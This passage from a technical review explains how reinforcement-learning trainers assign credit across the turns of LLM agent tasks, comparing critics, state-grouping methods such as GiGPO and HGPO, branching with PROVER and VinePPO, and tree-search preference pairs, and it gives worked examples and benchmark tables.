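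The critic required a lot of compute. T1's two networks ran alternately on the same hardware, and each had to fit in memory on its own. A smaller critic may be enough in some settings. When Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of 28 layers in VETTA's critic, the time spent on it fell by 87 per cent on ALFWorld and 91 per cent on WebShop, and success rates rose. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on fairly short tasks, so the result may not carry over to an agent like T1.

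### Critics that reason before predicting

If a critic with two layers does as well as one with 28, size may not be the main limitation. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They fixed one agent, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems, repeating the training ten times at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results at every size varied a lot with the random seed.

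They argue that an ordinary critic computes its value estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and computer scientists widely believe that a single pass can't solve all such problems, however wide the layers are. A critic that writes out intermediate steps doesn't have this limit. The argument is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that everyday tasks are that hard.

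So they built a critic that reasons in text first. It reads the problem, the partial solution and the agent's recent average success rate, discusses the progress so far and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by ten gives the predicted chance of success, v. Training has three stages:

1. The critic imitates evaluations written by GPT-5, mainly to learn the format and keep its reasoning to a manageable length.
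2. It learns by reinforcement, with the agent frozen and a reward of 1 − (R − v)². The average of this reward is highest when v equals the true chance of success.
3. It trains alongside the agent, so that its predictions keep up as the agent changes.

GPT-5 was a poor critic. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the 8-billion-parameter critic after reinforcement learning. GPT-5 may well be better at judging whether a solution is correct, but value is the chance that this particular agent will finish the task, which has to be learned from the agent's own results.

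Shan and colleagues also measured how often each critic picked the best of several possible next steps:

| Possible steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The reasoning critic is clearly better, but with eight options it still picks the wrong one two times in three. An eleven-point scale is also too coarse for a single score to reflect a turn that raises the chance of success by two or three percentage points, and long tasks may consist largely of such turns.

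An agent trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for one trained with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2 for one trained with GRPO. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the benchmarks. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO, though Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning offsets this. They didn't test agents that use tools, where the critic would have to reason about a much longer history at every turn.

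### Critics that see the answer

Another fix is to give the critic information that the agent doesn't have, which makes the prediction easier. For example, a critic that can see the solution to a Sudoku puzzle can judge a half-finished grid by comparing the two, instead of working out whether the grid can still be completed.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to agents that work with a person. In its programming task, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and can ask about the details for up to ten rounds. A Llama-3.1-70B model with access to the reference code simulates the person. Ten hidden tests determine whether the reward is 0 or 1. In a second task, the agent designs a web page, and the reward is its similarity to a reference page.

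The SWEET-RL critic receives the reference solution, so it can assess whether a question brought out a missing detail. It learns advantages directly instead of deriving them from values. Training uses pairs of recorded attempts, one better than the other, and adjusts the scores of individual turns so that the better attempt has the higher total. The critic is a language model, and a turn's score is the mean log-probability it assigns to the tokens of the response. Zhou and colleagues chose this form because it is close to what language models already do, and they found that the usual numerical output generalized worse.

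An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat other multi-turn training methods by six percentage points on both tasks and matched or exceeded GPT-4o. The colleague was simulated in both training and testing, so it is unclear how well the agent would do with real people.

Whether a critic can safely use hidden information depends on where that information comes from. Venkatraman and colleagues say that if the critic serves only as a baseline, the extra information must be independent of what the agent does next, given the history so far. A reference answer written in advance meets this condition, as do the agent's other attempts at the same task and their rewards, but later events in the same attempt don't.

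For example, suppose the critic's input for the turn 3 baseline already includes the error message that the bad edit will cause. The critic then predicts 0.45 instead of 0.60. Since 45 per cent of attempts succeed after the edit, the average credit for the edit becomes 0 instead of −0.15, and the agent never learns that it was a mistake. Including the final reward in the input would be even worse, because the critic would predict every outcome perfectly and every advantage would be zero.

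Permitted information can also mislead if the critic misuses it. For example, a coding agent may be one character away from the reference fix but about to open the wrong file. A critic that only measures closeness to the reference would rate this state highly, even though its value for this agent is low. Such errors only add noise at λ = 1, but they can bias the agent when λ is below 1 or when the critic's scores are used directly as rewards for each turn, as in SWEET-RL. Venkatraman and colleagues also warn that adding long text to the critic's input can make its predictions worse, even if the information is relevant.

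They tested privileged critics on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with λ = 1 throughout:

| Task | Extra information for the critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning puzzles, one attempt per task | Correct answer | Beat the ordinary critic, which levelled off earlier |
| Short reasoning puzzles, eight attempts per task | Correct answer | Small gain over the ordinary critic; both beat the group average |
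| Predicting the inputs or outputs of programs | Three other attempts and their rewards | Beat the group average; the ordinary critic fell slightly below it |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | Largest gain; the ordinary critic fell below the group average |

The privileged critic earned the highest training reward in all four settings, and its lead was larger where explained variance improved more. The results come from two or three runs each and don't include scores on held-out tasks. The comparison with the group average also doesn't account for the critic's extra computation.

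Where no useful hidden information exists, the trainer can at least limit the damage from a poor critic. Venkatraman and colleagues propose a baseline called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other attempts + ρ × V(s)

Training starts with ρ = 0, which ignores the critic. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the ρ that would have best predicted the rewards, and a smoothed version of it is used for the next batch. Using it on the same batch would make an attempt's baseline depend on its own reward. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, including one on formal proofs, but did worse than the plain group average on Sudoku. Liu and colleagues apply a similar check to a critic that also predicts the chance of success, giving this second output more influence as its predictions become more reliable. Their method improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage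 points over the baselines.

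## Can repeated and branched attempts replace the value function?

A critic predicts how often the agent will succeed from an intermediate state. A trainer can instead let the agent continue from that state several times and count the successes. Sometimes this requires no extra sampling, because separate attempts at a task happen to pass through the same state. Otherwise the trainer can branch, which means returning the agent to a chosen state and sampling new continuations.

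### Attempts that cross by chance

The attempts in a GRPO group all start from the same point, so their paths often cross. In a simulated shop, for example, several attempts may open the same page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, turn these crossings into credit with a method called GiGPO:

1. Sample a group of attempts at one task (eight in their experiments) and compute each attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage.
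2. For every turn, compute the return from there on, with later rewards discounted.
3. Use a lookup table to group all turns that began in the same environment state. An attempt that came back to a state appears in its group more than once.
4. Subtract the group's mean return from each turn's return. This is the step advantage. Dividing it by the group's standard deviation is optional.
5. Add the two advantages. A weight can scale the step advantage, but Feng and colleagues left it at 1.

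Suppose four of the eight attempts leave the same results page, and their returns from there are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The other four never see that page and all succeed, so the average reward for the whole group is 0.875. Without discounting or division, the credit for leaving the page is:

| Attempt | Return after the page | Step advantage | Whole-attempt advantage | Total credit |
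|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.875 | −1.625 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.375 |

The 0.75 replaces a critic's prediction. But the step advantage is still an actual return minus a value, like a critic's estimate at λ = 1, so the third attempt's click is penalized for everything that went wrong afterwards. When success is the only reward, a failed attempt has a return of 0 at every turn. That can never exceed a group's mean, so GiGPO can't give positive credit to a useful turn in a failed attempt.

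Within a successful attempt, only discounting separates good turns from bad ones. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the wrong item, goes back to the results and opens the right one, while another agent clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95 and a purchase one turn after the right click, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong item and 0 for going to the next page. The step advantages are +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60, which puts the three actions in the right order, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered.

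### States that never repeat, or only look alike

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld's household chores, more than 65 per cent of distinct states occurred at least twice in a group of attempts. Late in training, most state groups contained six to eight turns, because all eight attempts were doing much the same thing. Such groups are not very informative, because if every attempt makes the same choice, any difference in returns comes from later events.

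If no state repeats, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. This is likely when an agent edits files or browses the open web, because a single changed timestamp prevents an exact match. Looser matching can help. Yin and colleagues match two searches if the documents they retrieve overlap substantially. On BrowseComp-Plus, their method beat the best of several baselines, including GiGPO, by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The method also trains the agent to summarize its history, so the matching may not explain the whole gain.

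Matching can also pair states that aren't equivalent. Two attempts may reach the same results page when only one has already found that the first item is out of stock. The agent's prompt includes its recent history, so its chance of success may differ between the two attempts. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) addresses a related problem by avoiding comparisons between states that look alike but behave differently afterwards.

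*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO's step advantages with ones computed only from turns whose remembered history also matched, and found a notable bias. Using only these exact matches would avoid the bias, but with a memory of four past turns, only 19 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 9 per cent in WebShop had one. Training on exact matches alone failed.

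Their method, HGPO, keeps several groups for each turn. The widest group contains every turn taken from the same current state, the next contains only those whose previous state also matches, and so on. HGPO computes an advantage in each group and averages them, giving more weight to the stricter groups. With a memory of two turns, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In the results-page example, suppose the failed attempt shares one earlier state with attempts 1 and 4, and two earlier states with attempt 4 only. The failed attempt's advantages, again without division, are −0.75, −0.67 and −0.50, and their weighted average is −0.60.

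The idea is to trade some of the bias of the wide groups for some of the variance of the narrow ones. He and colleagues support it with a proof that assumes the groups' errors are uncorrelated. But the groups are nested and share returns, so their errors are correlated and the true variance will usually be higher than the formula gives.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matches whole transitions instead of states. If two attempts share the last three turns of history, take the same action and get the same result, SALT gives both turns the average of their GRPO advantages. Unmatched turns keep the advantage of their own attempt. In the earlier example, a useful search received +1 in one attempt and −1 in two others. SALT gives each copy −1/3, which still adds up to −1, so if the prompts and responses were identical, the update to the model would barely change. Averaging makes a difference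 when the matched turns aren't quite identical, for instance because their older history differs.

SALT's performance depends on how many turns of history it uses to match steps. With one turn, it merged too many steps and did worse than plain GRPO. With five, it merged so few that it performed much like GRPO. Group size also mattered. With four attempts per group, SALT did slightly worse than GRPO, but with eight or more it did better.

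*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GiGPO's groups but varies how far each turn relies on them. The method, GACA, measures how surprising a response was to the model that wrote it, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens. It divides this by the average for the attempt to get a score c, and then sets:

w = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

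credit = (1 − w) × whole-attempt advantage + w × step advantage

Suppose a turn in a successful attempt has a whole-attempt advantage of +1 and a step advantage of −0.5. If the response was routine, with c = 0.4, the turn's credit is +0.10. If it was surprising, with c = 1.6, the credit is −0.35. The reasoning is that surprise marks a point where the agent might have done something else, so comparing actions is more useful there. In a check on 32 pairs of states, the agent's resampled actions differed 18 per cent of the time in the higher-scoring state and 10 per cent in the lower-scoring one. This shows that the agent had alternatives in the higher-scoring states, but not that its choice affected the outcome.

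GACA reached 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 93.1 per cent for the best fixed weight and 88.5 per cent when the scores were shuffled within each attempt. These figures average three evaluations of a single selected checkpoint, not repeated training runs, so some of the gaps may be noise between runs.

### How much grouping helps

The table shows success rates from comparisons made within a single paper. All the agents are Qwen2.5 models trained with groups of eight attempts.

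| Comparison | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO → GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.7 | 77.6 → 90.8 | 56.8 → 65.0 | 66.1 → 72.8 |
| GRPO → GRPO with SALT | 81.8 → 85.2 | 72.5 → 77.8 | 72.2 → 74.7 | 72.4 → 76.2 |
| GiGPO → HGPO, memory of two turns | 90.2 → 92.8 | 93.3 → 95.4 | 66.5 → 71.5 | 77.6 → 78.5 |
| GiGPO → HGPO, memory of four turns | 93.3 → 94.9 | 95.6 → 96.0 | 73.2 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 79.3 |

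Every comparison shows an improvement, but its size is hard to determine because the baselines vary so much. With the 1.5B model, GRPO scores 72.8 per cent on ALFWorld in one paper and 81.8 in another. PPO ranges from 54.4 per cent in Feng and colleagues' paper to 83.5 in Li and colleagues'. Lengthening GiGPO's memory from two turns to four raised its 1.5B score on ALFWorld by more than switching to HGPO did. On WebShop, it raised the score by more than switching to HGPO did with the two-turn memory. HGPO had almost no benefit on ALFWorld with the larger model and four-turn memory.

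Li and colleagues also tested SALT with a 32B model on AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps. They matched steps using text embeddings. Success rose from 61.5 to 66.2 per cent on the normal test. On the harder test, their results table shows a rise of only 36.3 to 36.8 per cent, although their text gives the first figure as 30.1.

### Learning from what other attempts did next

GiGPO uses other attempts to judge the state before an action, but not the state after it. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for both, with a method called GRAFT. GRAFT joins all the attempts in a group into a graph, with states as points and actions as links. It sets the value of each final state to 1 or 0, then works backwards, giving each earlier state the average value of the states that followed it. The basic credit for an action is the change in value from the state before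 it to the state after it.

Suppose the click in the example's third attempt led to a product page that the other four attempts also reached by another route. Those four bought the item successfully, but the third chose the wrong size, so the product page has a value of 4/5, or 0.80. The four states that followed the results page have values of 1, 1, 0.80 and 1, so the results page has a value of 0.95. Without discounting, GRAFT gives the click an advantage of −0.15 and the wrong size −0.80. GiGPO's step advantages would be −0.75 and −0.80, so GRAFT locates the mistake much better.

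In training, though, GRAFT rescales this credit within each state's group. Removing the rescaling from a simplified version of the method cut the 1.5B model's ALFWorld success from 96.1 to 71.3 per cent, slightly below the 72.8 per cent that Yao and colleagues quote for GRPO. If a group contains only one action, rescaling makes its credit +1 or −1, however small the change in value. The agent therefore doesn't learn from the textbook advantage that motivates the method, and the good results are only indirect evidence for that advantage.

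The full method reached 97.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 82.3 on WebShop with the 1.5B model, and 98.4 and 82.8 with the 7B model. Yao and colleagues took the baseline figures from other papers.

They also report results for agents that answer questions by searching. Across seven datasets, GiGPO averaged 42.1 per cent with a 3B model and 47.2 with a 7B model, compared with 32.5 and 38.5 for Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents. More than half of that lead comes from one dataset, Bamboogle. Yao and colleagues give GRAFT's averages as 45.2 and 48.6, but the plain averages of its seven listed scores are 43.6 and 47.6. By those plain averages, GRAFT leads GiGPO by about 1.5 points with the smaller model and 0.5 with the larger.

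### Branching on purpose

With branching, trajectories no longer need to reach the same state by chance. Branching is simplest in mathematical reasoning, where the state is only the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) samples several continuations from each boundary between reasoning steps and uses their average reward as the value at that boundary. The credit for a step is again the temporal-difference error, but it is computed from these averages instead of predicted values. If the continuations come from the current policy, the value estimates are noisy but unbiased.

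Branching at every turn of a long agent task takes a great deal of compute. Assessing one 40-turn attempt with eight continuations per turn requires 320 continuations. The average one starts about halfway through, so they use as much compute as about 160 full attempts. Assessing all eight attempts in a group this way would use as much as about 1,280 full attempts. Doubling the length of the task doubles both the number of branching points and the average length of a continuation, so the compute quadruples.

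Even then, the estimates are rough. When the success rate is near 50 per cent, the difference in success rate between two sets of eight continuations has a standard error of 25 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a turn that changes the rate by five points.

Attempts can share their early turns so that the agent generates fewer turns in total. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced Tree-GRPO, which samples attempts as a tree whose nodes are complete agent turns and compares branches both within and across trees. For example, eight 20-turn attempts could come from a tree that splits in two at the start, with every branch splitting in two after turn 4 and again after turn 8. The agent would generate 8 + 16 + 96 = 120 turns instead of 160. But the eight attempts would contain only two different openings, so they would provide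 less information about early decisions than eight independent attempts. RTMC (rollout-tree Monte Carlo) avoids extra sampling by treating the overlaps between ordinary attempts as a tree, which makes it closer to GiGPO than to VinePPO.

### What a fair branch has to restore

Restoring only the conversation can give a false value. Suppose a trainer wants to measure the value just before turn 4 of the bug-fixing example, the turn in which the agent undid its bad edit and repaired the right line. The trainer gives the model the conversation up to that point but leaves the files as they were after the repair. The continuations start with the bug already fixed, so they succeed 85 per cent of the time instead of 45. The measured value is then the same before and after turn 4, so the most useful turn in the attempt gets no credit.

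A fair branch therefore has to restore everything that can affect what happens next:

- the files, databases, running programs and login sessions
- the agent's conversation, including any summary it has made of earlier turns
- the number of turns and the time it has left

A snapshot of a virtual machine or container can capture much of the environment's state. The trainer can also start again and repeat the recorded actions, but that works only if the environment responds the same way each time, and it may repeat side effects such as sending an email. Neither method can restore a live website that has changed in the meantime. Search over a fixed collection of documents is much easier to restore, because searching doesn't alter the collection. Whether to restore the environment's random-number generator is a separate choice, because doing so gives every branch the same random draws.

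*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted a tree method, SPO-tree, to ALFWorld. SPO-tree generated about a third fewer tokens than GRPO, but each training step took 7.2 minutes instead of 3.4. The paper attributes the overhead to branching in sequence and restoring the environment.

### Where to branch

If branching everywhere costs too much, the trainer has to choose. Jung and colleagues' method, PROVER, asks a separate language model to find a decision that may have made the difference. It works only on groups in which one, two or three of the eight attempts succeeded:

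1. The judge reads the shortest successful attempt, looks through the failures and picks a segment of up to four turns that seems to solve a problem on which the failures got stuck.
2. The trainer restores the environment immediately before and after that segment and samples eight continuations from each point.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the trainer adds the difference to the GRPO credit of every token the agent wrote in it. Otherwise nothing changes.

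For example, if three of eight continuations started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it succeed, the segment gets a bonus of 6/8 − 3/8 = 0.375. This takes 16 continuations, whereas running eight at each of 40 turns would take 320. The judge only selects where to measure, so its output can't directly become a reward.

Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters and report these success rates:

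| Method | ALFWorld, 2B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 2B | WebShop, 4B | Search, 2B | Search, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.1 | 93.8 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 84.1 | 93.3 | 39.0 | 44.9 | 37.8 | 41.2 |
| GiGPO | 85.8 | 97.0 | 44.6 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 41.8 |
| SPO-tree, fixed branching points | 57.0 | 92.3 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 42.9 |
| SPO-chain, attempt cut into thirds | 75.9 | 94.3 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
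| PROVER, random segment | not tested | 94.0 | not tested | 42.4 | not tested | 42.8 |
| PROVER | 90.8 | 98.3 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 39.8 | 47.0 |

The second row is the most useful control, because GRPO gets as many extra attempts as PROVER uses for its continuations (up to four more per group) and barely improves. PROVER with random segments averages slightly less than GRPO across the three tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on branching in the right place. Fixed branching points did badly with the smaller model, although Jung and colleagues had to simplify both SPO methods to make them feasible to run.

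The sizes of the gains are less certain because each figure averages three evaluations, not three training runs. Surprisingly, the 4B agent scored lower on search questions with the larger GPT-5.4 as the judge (43.8 per cent) than with GPT-5.4-mini (47.0 per cent). Either the larger model is a worse judge or results vary by several points between training runs.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) instead chooses branching points by difficulty. It branches near the limit of what the agent can reliably do, where a few good turns may bring the agent to a state from which it can already finish the task. The agent takes several short runs from such a point, then makes at least two attempts to finish from each distinct endpoint. The credit for a short run is the success rate from its endpoint minus the average over all the short runs. Each finishing attempt is credited with its own result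 minus the average of the other attempts from the same endpoint. For example, if two short runs reach an endpoint with a success rate of 0.75 and two reach one with a rate of 0.25, the average is 0.5, so the first two runs receive +0.25 and the other two receive −0.25.

Training begins near the end of a known successful attempt and moves the starting point backwards as the agent improves. This can produce useful comparisons on tasks where every attempt from the true start would fail, which neither GiGPO nor PROVER can do. The method reached 90.1 per cent on ALFWorld and 80.2 on WebShop with a 1.5B model, and 96.1 and 82.6 with a 7B model. These scores aren't directly comparable with the published scores for GRPO and GiGPO, because the method needs a successful reference attempt for each training task and they do not.

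### How choosing where to branch biases the counts

Choosing a branching point doesn't by itself bias the estimate. If the trainer picks the point first and then samples a fixed number of new continuations, their average result is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point. The estimate can become biased when the results influence the sampling.

Suppose the agent takes each of two actions half the time, and one always succeeds while the other always fails. The true value before the choice is 0.50. If the trainer samples more from promising branches, it might draw six continuations after the good action and two after the bad one. Averaging all eight gives 0.75. To avoid this error, the trainer has to average within each branch, then weight the branches by how often the agent would choose them.

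Stopping at the first success causes a similar error. If the true chance of success is 0.25 and the trainer estimates it as one divided by the number of tries, the estimate averages about 0.46.

PROVER samples a fixed number of continuations but keeps only the positive differences. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the bonus. If a segment makes no difference and the chance of success is 50 per cent both before and after it, comparing two sets of eight continuations will still show an improvement about 40 per cent of the time by luck. Because negative differences count as zero, the average bonus for this segment is about 0.10. For the same reason, PROVER never lowers the credit of a mistake in a successful attempt, so the bad edit at turn 3 would keep its undeserved +0.70.

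## How does tree search produce pairs of better and worse steps?

A trainer can use branching to compare actions as well as to evaluate states. From one state, the trainer tries several actions, continues from each and records which did better. The record is a preference pair, which consists of a shared history, a better action and a worse one. An agent can learn from stored pairs later without interacting with the environment again. The trainer can use Monte Carlo tree search to choose which actions to try and how often.

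### Searching from page to page

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, applied this search to web agents. Each point in their tree is a web page plus the agent's actions so far. The search repeats four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start from the first page and follow actions already in the tree, taking the one with the highest score each time.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a page with no explored actions, have the agent propose several and carry one out.
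3. **Simulation.** Let the agent continue to the end and collect the reward R, which is 1 or 0.
4. **Backing up.** Go back along the path and update the average reward, Q, of every action on it.

The score in the first phase is

Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / (1 + N(h′)))

where h is the current point in the tree, h′ is the point that action a leads to, and N counts visits. The first term favours actions that have worked. The second favours those with few tries, and the constant c sets its strength. Suppose a coding agent has found the function at fault, and the search has made ten attempts from there with three possible edits. With c = 1, the scores are:

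| Edit | Tries | Successes | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.07 |

The search tries A again. If A fails twice more, its average drops to 0.50 and the search turns to B.

The trainer compares the explored actions at each point and pairs any two whose values differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the table gives three pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. The last two pairs depend on a single try of C.

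### From a pair to a change in the model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, supplied the usual way to train on pairs, known as DPO. Write a⁺ for the better action and a⁻ for the worse one. The loss for the pair is

m = β log[π(a⁺ | h) / π_ref(a⁺ | h)] − β log[π(a⁻ | h) / π_ref(a⁻ | h)]

loss = −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the agent before this training, and β controls how far the agent may move from it.

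The formula is derived from the policy that maximizes reward, r, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference. That policy is π_ref(a | h) exp(r/β) / Z(h), where Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(h). Rafailov and colleagues then assume that a⁺ beats a⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻). Both actions share the history h, so Z(h) cancels, leaving m. The agent therefore needs no separate reward model, although its own probabilities imply one.

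Suppose the reference gives the better edit a probability of 0.10 and the worse one 0.40. Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.5, if training moves the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.20, m rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.34. Each update raises log π(a⁺) and lowers log π(a⁻) with the same weight, βσ(−m), which shrinks as the agent learns the preference.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two edits change relative to each other. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 would give the same loss, even though both edits have become less likely and some third action more likely. To prevent this, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds a term that directly raises the probability of successful attempts. Without this term, the agent's average reward on database queries fell from 61.3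 to 31.7 out of 100.

### Agent Q on a live booking site

Putta and colleagues tested their method on OpenTable, a restaurant-booking website, where a task took 13.9 steps on average. The agent was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. At each page, a critic made from the same base model ranked the proposed actions by picking the best, removing it and choosing again from the rest. The ranking guided the search and also entered the value used to form pairs:

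value = α × average reward from the search + (1 − α) × value from the ranking

GPT-4-V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether each booking had succeeded.

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained for the task | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on search pairs, without self-critique | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on search pairs, with self-critique (Agent Q) | 81.7% |
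| Fine-tuned agent, searching during the test | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, searching during the test | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement from 18.6 to 81.7 per cent comes from imitating successes. Replacing whole-attempt pairs with search pairs, which compare outcomes more finely, added 3.4 points. Self-critique, in which the model evaluates its own actions, added another 6.5. The fine-tuned agent also did better with search during the test than Agent Q did without it.

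On WebShop, where tasks averaged 6.8 steps, step-level training scored only 0.9 points higher than DPO on whole attempts. Putta and colleagues explain that outcomes alone are enough to assign credit on such short tasks.

### Pairs without a search tree

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ETO, which makes pairs from whole attempts. The agent first learns to imitate expert attempts, then tries each training task itself. If its attempt scores lower than the expert's, the two form a pair. The DPO loss has the same form, but uses the probability of all the agent's actions in an attempt instead of the probability of a single action. This lowers the probability of good turns in the failed attempt along with the bad ones, much as uniform credit does.

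Xiong and colleagues' method, IPR, locates the mistake more precisely. It replays the expert's attempt up to some turn, lets the agent choose the next action, and samples five continuations from the agent's action and five from the expert's. If the agent's action does worse by more than a threshold, and its full attempt also earned less, IPR stores a pair. Both sides of the pair contain everything from that turn onwards, so training still penalizes the agent's later actions along with the mistake.

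| Method | What each pair compares | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Two whole attempts | One final reward each |
| IPR | Two endings after a shared beginning | Average of five continuations, plus the final rewards |
| Agent Q | Two actions at one page | Search average mixed with self-critique |

With Llama-2-7B, IPR beat ETO on WebShop (an average reward of 71.3 against 67.4) and on unfamiliar ALFWorld chores (74.7 against 72.4), but took about three times as long to train. These scores are the best from several rounds of training, which makes both methods look better because performance eventually fell. IPR's WebShop score dropped from 71.3 after four rounds to 68.1 after five.

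### When the label is wrong

Finer pairs help only if the labels are good enough. Song and colleagues also tried labelling single actions by one final reward. Preference training with these labels cut the agent's average reward on WebShop from 63.1 to 8.3. With a lower learning rate and a larger β, the agent reached 62.8, while training on whole-attempt pairs raised it to 67.4.

Comparing two actions by five continuations each is more reliable than using one, but it still puts some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose one action leads to success 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With five continuations each, the better action scores higher 63 per cent of the time, the worse one scores higher 17 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. If ties are discarded, about one in five of the stored pairs is backwards. Requiring a gap of at least two successes cuts this to about one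 in eight, but discards nearly half of the untied pairs. When Xiong and colleagues checked their WebShop pairs against a hand-written score for each page, up to 82 per cent were in the right order.

A pair also doesn't record how much better one step is than the other. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 produce the same label as 0.6 and 0.3. Putta and colleagues prove that DPO can recover the best policy, under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, if a⁺ wins with probability σ(Q⁺ − Q⁻). Under that condition, a⁺ would win 67 per cent of the time in the first pair and 57 per cent in the second. Their algorithm always labels the step with the higher value as the winner, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

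### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes fewer pairs and checks each one. It starts from an agent's failed attempts. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives to the agent's action and scores all six. Where the agent's action scores badly and an alternative scores well, the agent continues from the alternative. The two actions become a training pair only if that new attempt succeeds.

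They compared methods with the same 8-billion-parameter agent on 103 text questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 35.9% |
| ETO | 38.9% |
| DPO at every step, labelled by a model's scores | 38.9% |
| IPR | 44.6% |
| Verified critical steps | 49.5% |

Using 671 verified pairs beat using 4,126 unverified ones by 5.9 points, so verification mattered more than quantity. But much of the gain depends on Claude's better actions. The score was 42.7 per cent when both actions in each pair came from the agent itself.

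The verification can also mislabel steps, because the method doesn't retry the original action. Suppose the agent would succeed 30 per cent of the time after the original action or any of the five alternatives. If the method tries all five alternatives, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and the method will then store the step as "critical" even though the choice of action made no difference.

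Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, instead build pairs during online training, from attempts that the agent has already made. Their method, MCGPO, splits each group of eight attempts in half. One half supplies two different actions taken in similar situations, and the other half supplies the success rates that decide which is better. Each pair then gets a weight:

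weight = difference in success rate × n / (n + κ) × quality of the match

where n is the number of attempts behind the less-tested action and κ is a constant. This restores the size of the difference and discounts thin evidence. The evidence was usually thin: in 78 per cent of WebShop pairs, n was 1. The labels agreed with the outcomes of the attempts that supplied the actions about 74 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

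Adding these pairs to an existing online method raised success by 0.5 to 1.5 points with Qwen2.5 models, which is within the usual spread between training runs. On WebShop with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were 4.0 and 5.2 points, and all six paired runs improved. In the 4-billion-parameter tests, weighting the pairs added about 1.6 points, and taking labels from the other half added about 2.4. The matching on WebShop relies on information from the task's scorer, which many real tasks lack.

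Online training now uses trees too. Ji and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 or 1, comparing branches within a tree gives the same form of update as step-level DPO, with only the weight differing. Both raise the probability of the winning branch and lower that of the losing one. Ji and colleagues also explain that Monte Carlo tree search stayed mostly offline because it runs attempts one after another, whereas language-model servers work best with many in parallel.

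The older method is still used where states are easy to copy. For example, *Learning How to Cube* (2026) builds search trees for logic problems and uses DPO to train a model on the best and worst decision at each point.

### Old data and websites that can't be rewound

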